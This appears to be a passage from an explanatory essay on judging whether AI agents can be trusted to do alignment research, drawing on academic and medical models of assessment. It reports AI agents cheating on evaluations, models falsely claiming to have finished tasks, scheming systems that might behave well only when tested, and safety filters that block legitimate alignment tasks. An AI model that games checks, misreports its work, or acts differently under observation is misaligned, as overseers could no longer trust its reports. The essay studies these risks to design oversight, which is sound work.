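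Anthropic's two studies resemble letters of this kind. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude models proposed the methods, checked them for cheating and carried out the audits. The checks found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of those cases, an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. The count includes only the cheating that Claude recognised, and models with similar training may share blind spots.

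Developers' reports can still be informative, particularly when they admit weaknesses. As in an advisor's letter, specific limits are more useful than general praise. Wen and colleagues reported both the cheating and the disappointing result on Claude Sonnet 4. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a similarly mixed assessment from OpenAI, whose agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. OpenAI added that people were still central to AI development.

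Outsiders see less of the system but have less reason to exaggerate. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and graded them by the standard it expects of employees. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the October 2026 round used six models and 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the work is 65% automated. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it.

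The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. Hong and colleagues found that the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into practical experiments.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Excellent benchmark results therefore don't show that a model can do an employee's work.

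Epoch's tasks are few, reflect one organisation's standards and aren't alignment research. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an overall score of 19.3%. But safety filters sometimes block models from attempting the alignment tasks, so a low score on those tasks may be a poor measure of ability.

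The alignment researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public benchmark that tests whether an AI system is aligned enough to do safety research independently. Anyone deciding whether to let a system do so will therefore depend heavily on what its developer reports.

### Whose judgement an AI system shows

Assessors judge a postdoc's independence partly by how far the work has moved from the advisor's. An AI system has no single advisor. It has learned from a vast amount of published work, and developers usually train it further on answers that people rated highly. When it picks a promising experiment, it may be using good research judgement or only predicting what its raters would approve of.

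The agents in Chen and colleagues' study stayed close to the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an earlier paper. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. These agents would look very dependent by the measures that assessors apply to postdocs.

Those choices may have been right, just as a postdoc may be right to stay on the advisor's topic. The agents also switched to another approach on two of the behaviours once it worked better. Chen and colleagues got more unusual methods by rejecting any that another AI model considered too familiar. The winning sycophancy method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. In audits, the more novel method for sycophancy did worse, but the one for power-seeking did much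 better. If developers can raise or lower novelty this way, novelty is weak evidence of an AI system's own judgement.

Wen and colleagues question whether a system needs research taste if it can try enough different ideas. They have a point when tests take few resources and the score measures the right thing, because 150 attempts can make up for a lot of poor choices. But if the research question is poor, more attempts won't help, because they all address that same question.

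*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, March 2026) predicted that AI would soon automate most well-specified experiments. People would still have to turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which directions matter, and Africa didn't expect that to change within 18 months. The Anthropic studies fit this prediction but don't test it, because the researchers never gave that work to the agents.

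A more direct test of independence is whether a system disagrees with its developers when they are wrong. Assessors could give it a data set with a known answer and vary only what the developers say they believe. If its conclusion changes with their opinion, it reflects their judgement rather than its own. Passing would be a good sign, but a system could pass and still favour whatever its raters liked during training. The test would miss this bias because changing the instructions doesn't change the training.

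### People as the funding body

Once AI agents choose the research directions and write the safety assessments, people would mainly allocate computing time and decide whether to believe the results. Bowkis and colleagues compare people at this stage to a funding body.

Expert reviewers often disagree about the same grant application, which is a discouraging precedent for judging AI alignment researchers. Funders also have protections that people judging an AI might not have. A funder can have somebody read every application, but Chen and colleagues' agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them. If a funder supports a mistaken project, a rival laboratory may find the mistake, but an AI agent's rivals may be copies of it that could miss the same mistake. A funder's loss is mostly limited to the grant, while a developer that believes a mistaken safety assessment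 may release a dangerous AI system.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no AI agent is secretly working against the people in charge. Those people need an accurate and reassuring estimate of how likely the next AI system is to be scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal of its own.

Producing that estimate seems to involve hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People are good at some fuzzy tasks, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, but they may be much worse at judging what a laboratory test shows about a powerful AI system in the outside world. Researchers can't safely test that system where it could cause a catastrophe, so they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and somebody has to judge how much those substitutes show. The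 student with the dye test also relied on a substitute, but she could have checked it by counting the cells.

Training can also raise the share of errors that reviewers miss. If people reward research that looks correct, an AI system learns to avoid the mistakes they notice but not the others. Suppose a system's papers contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80. Training removes three-quarters of those 80 and none of the other 20. The papers now contain 40 errors, and reviewers would miss half of them instead of a fifth.

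The research in this example has improved, because it has fewer visible errors and the number of hidden ones hasn't increased. But reviewers who find 20 mistakes where they used to find 80 may trust the rest of the work far more than they should. It would be worse if the system also learned to turn visible errors into hidden ones.

Reviewers may also miss mistakes of a kind they haven't seen before. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that designs a test for scheming and puts the word "scheming" in the name of the test file, which reveals the test to the model. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. This error is trivial to fix, but subtler ones may not be, and people may be unable to follow some future arguments.

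Models already misreport difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29% of samples that it had finished. People can catch many such errors now, but that may become more difficult as the tasks get harder.

AI agents' errors may also be correlated, because the agents share training data and methods. If ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI models form a personality, and the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong. Even if each paper states its own uncertainty carefully, people could become far too confident by treating the ten as independent evidence.

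In most sciences, later work eventually corrects such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and this did little harm in the decades before experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on later correction, because a misaligned system might already be in use by the time they discover the error.

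They conclude that AI agents must do the fuzzy tasks reliably the first time, and that nobody yet knows how to train them to do so. Developers could train agents on similar tasks with known answers, but would then have to predict whether the skill carries over. Developers could also break a hard judgement into parts that people can check, but would have to combine the parts correctly when errors in the parts are correlated.

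### What correlated errors cost

A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose that n reviewers are equally accurate, that each one's error has variance σ², and that any two reviewers' errors have correlation ρ. The error in their average judgement then has variance

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent reviewers would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the group is worth:

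n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.5 therefore count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers of the same kind hardly helps, because any number of them would count as at most 1/ρ independent reviewers, which is 2 in this case.

| Correlation between errors | What 10 reviewers are worth | What 1,000 reviewers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
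| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula also applies to papers. Suppose people initially think the next AI system is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Ten papers then report reassuring results, each twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. If the papers' errors are independent, the odds that the system is safe rise to 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that it is unsafe. If the errors follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.5, the ten papers count as only 1.8 independent papers. The odds are then about 3.5 to 1, which leaves about a 22% chance that the system is unsafe.

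Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate the correlation for AI research, which probably varies between questions, but they warn that it can change suddenly. If many papers' conclusions depend on models lacking some ability, a new model that has it may invalidate them all at once.

### Why mathematics is easier

People don't need to trust an AI mathematician's judgement if a computer can check its proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a proof he had made with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that a prose draft ran past 250,000 pages. No referee could read that, but Alpöge posted the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and mathematicians found that it compiles.

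OpenAI's AI-made proof about Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, is a similar case. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased.

For proofs like these, it doesn't matter whether the AI system had good taste or explained itself honestly, because the checker rejects an invalid step whoever wrote it. People still have to confirm that the code states the theorem they care about, but that is much less work than checking the proof, and mathematicians largely agree on what the theorem means.

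Nobody has a comparable statement of "this AI system is safe" that a computer could check. Africa gives the example of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well to hide other aims. Researchers would need to define deceptive alignment precisely enough to write a test, and then be confident that the test measures the right thing.

### How well the argument holds up

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has some of the same faults. People also want reviewers' approval, share textbooks and follow fashions. Transformer gives the example of a 2006 paper that helped establish one theory of Alzheimer's disease and guided research for nearly 20 years, despite clear evidence of fraud.

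So the useful comparison is with the people AI agents would replace. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to spot than human ones, but they don't measure the difference. If people had too little time to do the research themselves, even a somewhat less reliable AI researcher could be an improvement, provided the developer didn't become more confident than the work justified.

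Repeated testing is a better answer to the argument. Assessors could give an AI system hundreds of research problems whose solutions appeared after its training data ended. They could also have one AI system hide errors in a set of papers, then count how many the reviewers find. Bowkis and colleagues propose both kinds of experiment. Assessors could estimate ρ by giving several models the same questions and measuring how often they get the same ones wrong.

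But all these tests need known answers, so they cover only questions that somebody can already settle. An AI system may also behave differently in a test than it does at work.

Chen and colleagues avoided much of the problem by choosing failures with public benchmarks, so they could test whether a fix worked without relying on a fallible reviewer. That makes this kind of research a good place to start automating. Somebody still has to judge whether the benchmarks cover the failures that matter, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that rare or new failures may have no benchmark.

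Africa reports a more hopeful view from Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic researcher, who thinks people could verify the case for a system's safety through independent lines of evidence. The formula supports Carlsmith if the lines are independent, because five lines with no shared errors are worth more than any number whose errors correlate at 0.5. A developer could get such lines by combining different research methods, AI systems from other companies and reviewers from outside the field, then checking whether they fail on different questions. This would still not be enough if aligning a superhuman system requires arguments that people can't follow, as some researchers suspect.

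Researchers can learn safely from some failures of today's systems, so the claim that there is no safe way to do so is too strong. Wen and colleagues worked hard to make their tasks resistant to cheating, but the agents still found several ways to cheat. The researchers could learn from this because they had the correct answers and nothing important depended on the result. Bowkis and colleagues agree that people can often catch misalignment in current models. Their argument is strongest for systems that are more capable than their reviewers, and nobody knows how many of today's lessons will apply to them.

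## Deciding how far to defer to an AI alignment researcher

Developers already let AI agents run alignment experiments, so they have to decide which of the agents' conclusions to act on without fully checking them. A developer might start by having an AI system run safety evaluations that people have chosen. If that went well, the system would choose which evaluations to run, and eventually it would judge whether a new model is safe to release.

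The developer could make this decision in six steps: name the task, choose the evidence, choose the assessors, decide how closely to check the work, set a time limit, and state what would end the arrangement. These steps are inferred from how universities and hospitals judge people and from what AI safety researchers have proposed, and are not an established procedure.

### Trusting a system with everything or with one task

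Redwood Research's essay distinguishes full deference from task-by-task deference. Under full deference, people rely on AI systems for everything, including strategy, and would be in trouble if those systems were seeking power. Under task-by-task deference, people rely on a system for some work and keep checking or controlling the rest. According to the essay, task-by-task deference is likely to matter well before anyone defers fully. For example, if AI systems were ready for everything except strategic choices, people could keep making those choices until a later system could take over.

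The essay's rough standard for alignment is that things should go about as well as if "a group of relatively virtuous safety researchers" were doing the work. The comparison is sensible because the realistic alternative is also imperfect, but the standard is so loose that a developer would struggle to test whether a system meets it. Safety researchers disagree strongly about what to do, and the essay suggests that any of several well-known researchers who disagree with each other would probably have good enough judgement.

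Another proposal is to compare AI agents with the particular people they would replace. Handing over a task improves safety if the agents are more capable than those people in every way that matters for the task and at least as trustworthy, meaning that they stay about as safe as they looked in testing until the task is done. On this view, human oversight isn't always safer, since people also leak secrets and make mistakes. Capability is easier to check than trustworthiness, because a developer can watch for several months whether the agents outperform its staff. That test wouldn't establish trustworthiness, since an agent hiding bad intentions could also pass it.

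One critic thinks developers shouldn't make verified alignment the entry requirement, because they would first have to specify what counts as misalignment, which is part of the work they want to hand over. Scientists rely on results they haven't reproduced, partly because they can question their colleagues and hold them responsible. The critic would therefore ask whether a system can handle cases its rules don't settle, whether it does so predictably, and whether people can find and correct its errors.

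The critic is right that a developer can delegate some things without proof of alignment, but the proposal mostly changes what the developer has to verify. The developer still has to check that the system is predictable and correctable, and a system that recognises tests could appear to be both when it isn't.

There is also a mathematical reason to delegate one kind of task at a time. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, start from an earlier theorem about a person and an agent who want the same things but have different beliefs. The person doesn't know exactly what the agent believes. Let Eₚ be the person's expectation of some quantity X, and Eₐ the agent's. The person totally trusts the agent if

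Eₚ[X | Eₐ(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every threshold t. In words, whenever she learns that the agent expects at least t, she expects at least t too. The theorem is that she should be willing to delegate every possible decision to the agent if and only if she totally trusts it.

The requirement is stricter if the person delegating and the agent may also have different values. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that the person should delegate everything only if the agent shares every strict preference she would have after learning what the agent believes and wants.

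Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In an example from the paper, a woman thinks the chance of rain is 50%, and somebody will offer her a bet that pays $1 if it rains. A forecaster will say either 60% or 40%, but she thinks he is so underconfident that it always rains when he says 60% and never when he says 40%. Whatever the bet's price, she expects to do at least as well by letting him decide as by deciding herself. At 50 cents, she expects him to buy the bet only when it will rain.

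She still shouldn't let him decide everything. Suppose somebody offers the bet at 90 cents, but only when the forecast is 60%. By her own beliefs she would gain 10 cents every time, but he would always refuse.

The theorem assumes that both sides maximise expected utility, which people and AI systems don't reliably do. Herrmann and colleagues think opaque AI systems would make the problem harder. Their result suggests that a developer can't establish total trust by testing, because total trust covers every possible question and any test covers only some. The developer can still collect useful evidence about one kind of question.

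### Naming the task

Medicine has the better device for this step, the entrustable professional activity, because it sets limits on the work. For running evaluations, the developer could write:

- The system runs 15 named test suites, with 20 runs of each, on models no more capable than the developer's current best.
- It has no internet access and cannot change the tests or the scoring code.
- It reports every run, including failed and repeated ones.
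- Staff may use its scores to compare training methods without checking them first, but not to decide on a release.

The limits on access matter even if the system is competent. Herrmann and colleagues point out that an agent with more options than a person can also get into worse situations, so delegating to it may leave a developer worse off, even if the developer trusts its judgement.

The other two jobs are harder to define because people can't evaluate them in the same way. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which people can evaluate with experiments, from conceptual alignment research, which they can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Empirical research includes training a model on insecure code to see whether it becomes misaligned, while conceptual research includes working out a new threat that nobody can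 yet test for.

Carlsmith distinguishes empirical from conceptual research by how people can check the work, not by how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it made predictions that astronomers could test, so Carlsmith wouldn't count it as conceptual research. He is fairly optimistic about automating empirical work because people have a good record of evaluating it in other sciences. Their record is much worse in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future. He proposes automating empirical research first and using it to improve the methods for evaluating everything else.

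This plan is promising, but empirical work can depend on someone thinking of the right check. The student with the dye test could have settled her question by counting the cells, so her work was empirical by Carlsmith's definition. She went wrong because it didn't occur to her to count them. If an AI system points out a flaw in an experiment, people can usually check whether the flaw is real, but they can't easily check a report that the experiment has no flaws.

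On Carlsmith's distinction, running evaluations is clearly empirical. Choosing them is partly empirical, because later events may show that the system left out an important test. Judging whether a model is safe is partly conceptual, because someone has to decide how far the results apply to untested situations. That judgment is too broad to be a single activity, so the developer should also split it into smaller ones, such as estimating how often a model will deceive users in ordinary conversations.

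### Choosing the evidence

For running evaluations, hospitals again have the better method, which is to let the trainee do the task and check everything. Suppose the system does 300 trial runs, staff repeat all of them, and they find no serious errors. The true error rate might still not be zero. If the rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound on p at 95% confidence:

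p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

| Independent trials | Serious errors found | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The 300 clean runs consist of 20 runs of each of 15 test suites. If the runs are independent, they suggest an error rate below about 1%. But if the system misinterprets a suite, it will probably get all 20 runs wrong, so for mistakes of that kind the developer has only 15 trials, and the upper bound is about 18%. Testing 15 new suites would help lower that bound, while another 300 runs of the same suites would barely change it.

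Watching the system work is a much weaker test of how well it chooses evaluations, because a poor choice may not become apparent for months. Academia's approach is better here, since it examines choices that a researcher made without the advisor. Few AI systems have a record of such choices. Kanke cites a risk assessment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas.

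A developer can partly make up for this with known-answer tests, in which people already know how the research turned out but the system doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking the notes, code and intermediate documents from a completed project, asking an AI agent to continue it, and comparing the agent with the people who did the work. The project must have finished after the agent's training data ends. Redwood Research's essay suggests using unpublished work from organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose research may resemble the hardest alignment questions.

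*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) ran such a test, giving leading AI agents the questions from two papers that had been submitted to a conference but not published. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and newer agents may do better, but other studies have found a similar gap between engineering and research.

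Realistic starting conditions matter too. *ARE-bench* (2026) has 75 tasks from researchers' own unfinished projects, with outdated files, failed attempts and decisions made in earlier sessions. It also scores whether agents respect those decisions, and finds that tests that ignore the decisions can overestimate the agents. An agent running safety evaluations might disregard an earlier decision by using an old version of a test that the team had already found to be faulty.

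Known-answer tests have several gaps:

- They cover only questions that people managed to answer. *Into the Unknown* (2026) notes that research benchmarks usually grade agents against a standard that exists because a person already did the work.
- An agent that takes a better route than the original researchers may get a low mark for being different.
- The notes can give away the hardest part. If they already say which question to study, the test doesn't show whether the agent would have asked it.
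- Researchers are more likely to keep good records of projects that worked, so the tests may contain too few ideas that an agent ought to abandon.

Carlsmith adds that these tests are harder to build for conceptual research, because experts often disagree about the right answer. He suggests testing narrower questions that they agree on, or planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and seeing whether people can find them with an AI system's help. A developer could test forecasting by asking about events that happened after the system's training data ends.

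Suppose our developer finds 20 older models whose serious failures were discovered only after testing. The developer gives the system everything the testers knew at the time, and the system chooses evaluations that would have exposed the failure in 18 cases. The upper bound on its miss rate is then about 28%. The original testers missed all 20, but the developer picked the cases for that reason, so this doesn't show that the system is better than they were. The test also excludes failures that nobody has noticed yet.

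The numbers are least useful for judging whether a new model is safe. Suppose the system reviews the evidence on ten earlier models, calls all ten safe, and none of them causes serious harm. Even if all ten verdicts are counted as correct, the 95% upper confidence bound on the system's error rate is 26%. A program that always printed "safe" would have the same record, so the record doesn't show that the system can detect an unsafe model.

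The developer could do better by training 30 small models with hidden flaws. If the system caught every one, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 9.5%, but that bound would apply only to flaws people know how to create. A more capable model might have a different kind of flaw, and repeating the test with 3,000 flawed models wouldn't show whether the system could catch it.

Redwood Research's essay gives further reasons why behavioural tests, which look at what a system does rather than how it works inside, can't provide much assurance about full deference. Some of the work, such as building a more capable successor, is too dangerous to try even once as a test. The real project might also involve thousands or hundreds of thousands of copies working for months, while a test would have to be smaller. The essay mostly assumes that developers have separately ruled out scheming, since a scheming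 system could behave well just because it suspected it was being tested.

A developer could run a test a fifth as long as the real project, so length is the smaller problem. The larger problem is that people might need months or years to check several years' worth of conceptual work. The essay suggests deliberately training systems with weaker oversight, measuring how well they do on harder tasks that people can still check, and extrapolating from the trend. That would be worth doing, although the extrapolation is least certain for the tasks that matter most.

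### Choosing the assessors

Academia offers a better model than hospitals for choosing who assesses an AI alignment researcher. Adelaide University, for example, has rules against examiners with close ties to the candidate or the advisors. Hospitals rely more on supervisors who know the trainee, but a developer has more to gain from overrating its own system than a hospital has from overrating a trainee.

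The developer's staff should still supply the evidence, because they have seen the system fail. But the people who decide should include outsiders whose pay doesn't depend on the answer. An AI system from another company could also help, if it makes different mistakes.

Assessors also need testing. Suppose reviewers catch a share q of serious errors. If they find none in n independent trials, the upper bound on the true error rate is about

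3 / (qn)

With 300 trials, the bound is 1.25% if reviewers catch 80% of errors and 10% if they catch 10%. If nobody knows what share they catch, there is no bound.

A developer can estimate q by planting errors. If it hides 50 mistakes in the system's reports and reviewers find 40, they catch about 80% of mistakes like those. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a similar plan, which would give safety researchers faulty AI outputs, or a faulty model, without telling them. If they missed fairly simple flaws, they would probably miss complex ones. Its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, but that a similar approach might.

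In our case, staff who repeat an evaluation will notice nearly every wrong score, so q is close to 100% for these errors. But they could all fail to notice that the evaluation measures the wrong thing. Planted errors help only if they resemble real ones, and Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make some mistakes that people wouldn't think of. When judging a new model's safety, q could be 80% for familiar mistakes and almost zero for the mistake that matters.

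### Setting the degree of checking

Medicine's levels of supervision suit this step better than academia's large jumps, because they let people reduce checking gradually. On the evidence above, reasonable levels for the three jobs would be:

| Job | What the system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Running evaluations | Runs them and reports the scores | Repeat a random sample, and every result that could affect a release |
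| Choosing evaluations | Proposes a list | Write their own list first, then run both |
| Judging a new model's safety | Sets out the arguments for and against release | Make the decision and commission outside checks |

These levels are judgements about an invented case, and a real developer might have better evidence or more to lose. Checking needn't slow the system down much. Carlsmith notes that an automated research process could keep going while people evaluate its work and step in only when they find a problem.

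If AI agents completed 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, repeating all of them would take 5,000 people working eight-hour days. The developer therefore has to check a sample, and should choose it at random so that the system can't predict which runs people will repeat. A random sample measures common errors well but will probably miss a single disastrous one, so staff should also repeat every run that could affect a release.

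Two separate lists help with choosing evaluations because people who had seen the system's list might simply approve it. Suppose that over six months the combined lists expose 15 serious failures. The system's list exposed 13, the people's exposed 11, and 9 appeared on both. So the people found 9 of the system's 13, or about 69%. If they find 69% of all failures, their 11 suggest a total of about 16:

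13 × 11 / 9 ≈ 15.9

Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Here it suggests that only about one failure is missing from both lists, which would be a good reason to rely on the system more. But the method assumes the system and the people choose what to test independently. If both learned what to test from the same papers, they will tend to miss the same failures, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also leaves out any failure for which no evaluation exists.

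Redwood Research's essay says that full deference to AI systems only slightly above the minimum necessary ability is probably the best available option in an emergency where a developer can't gain more time. It tentatively puts the chance that such systems would manage the risks at over 90%, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside threats.

That estimate depends on the good start, which behavioural tests have trouble establishing. So the disagreement is partly about time. Waiting six months for people to check the work does harm if it lets a less careful developer release a dangerous system first. If the developer can wait, or can persuade others to wait, the case for unchecked release decisions is weak. A developer that benefits from moving quickly shouldn't be the only judge of whether it can wait.

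### Setting a term

A research grant is the better model for how long the arrangement should last, because it has an end date and the investigator must apply again. A medical student's permission to do check-ups also expires, but only after a year without practice. Under that rule, an AI system running thousands of evaluations a month could keep its permission forever, because it would never be out of practice.

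An AI system can change overnight, so a time limit alone isn't enough. The developer could let the system run evaluations for three months or until anyone changes its model, instructions or tools, whichever comes first. *SCALES-AI* has a similar rule for AI tools in medical teaching. This permission should also end when the system starts testing a much more capable model, even if the system itself hasn't changed, because an evaluator that is reliable on today's models may miss what a stronger model does.

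Short terms require a lot of checking. If checking one trial run takes two hours, 300 runs take 600 hours for each new version. A developer that updates its system every two weeks would soon be tempted to skip the checks. It could repeat only 60 runs after minor updates, but 60 clean runs on their own only support an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate. The earlier 300 runs would also count only if someone showed that the update didn't affect how the system does this task.

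At renewal, the developer can use the random checks from the previous term, which are better evidence than the original trials because the system was doing real work. Good results would justify another term of running evaluations, but letting the system choose which evaluations to run would need separate evidence. As NIH does with the K99/R00 award, the developer should say in advance what results would qualify the system for the next stage, so that it can't lower the standard when a release is late.

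### Stating what would end the arrangement

Hospitals are much better than funders at withdrawing trust, because a supervisor can step back in at any moment. To act as quickly, the developer should write down the grounds for suspending the system before it starts work, and give someone outside the product team the power to suspend it.

The developer needs a numerical rule for ordinary mistakes, because even a good system makes some. Suppose staff repeat 100 randomly chosen runs a month, and the developer accepts serious errors in 1% of runs. It could suspend the system after four or more serious errors in a month. A system with a 1% error rate would be suspended in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 5%, the system would be suspended in about 74% of months. Suspending after two or more errors would catch the change sooner, but it would also suspend the acceptable system in about a quarter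 of months, and staff might start to ignore the rule.

Dishonesty should have no such allowance, because it casts doubt on everything else the system has reported. If the system even once invents a result or deliberately tries to hide a failed run, the developer should suspend the arrangement until people understand why. The developer should also repeat any of the system's earlier work that affected important decisions.

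Redwood Research's essay proposes giving part of this job to the AI systems themselves. Under full deference, they would keep reassessing how well deference was going and bring people back in if that seemed better. This could help because the systems may notice problems that people can't, but a system with poor judgement may also misjudge whether to stop deference. The essay adds that if AI systems were better than people at repairing the situation, and nobody could slow things down, stopping deference might make matters worse even if it was going badly.

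Ceasing to rely on the AI system is only useful if people can still do the work. A team that hasn't run an evaluation by hand for a year may have forgotten how, or the staff who knew may have left. The medical rule about lack of practice therefore makes more sense for the people than for the AI system. The developer could have its staff run one complete test suite each month without the system's help, and compare the results.

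Suspending the system works well for mistakes in running evaluations, because staff can repeat the affected runs. It works less well for mistakes in choosing evaluations, since a missing test may go unnoticed until a model fails. If the system wrongly judges a new model to be safe, the developer may not find out until after release. The developer could then stop asking the system for advice, but the model might already have caused serious harm or been copied.
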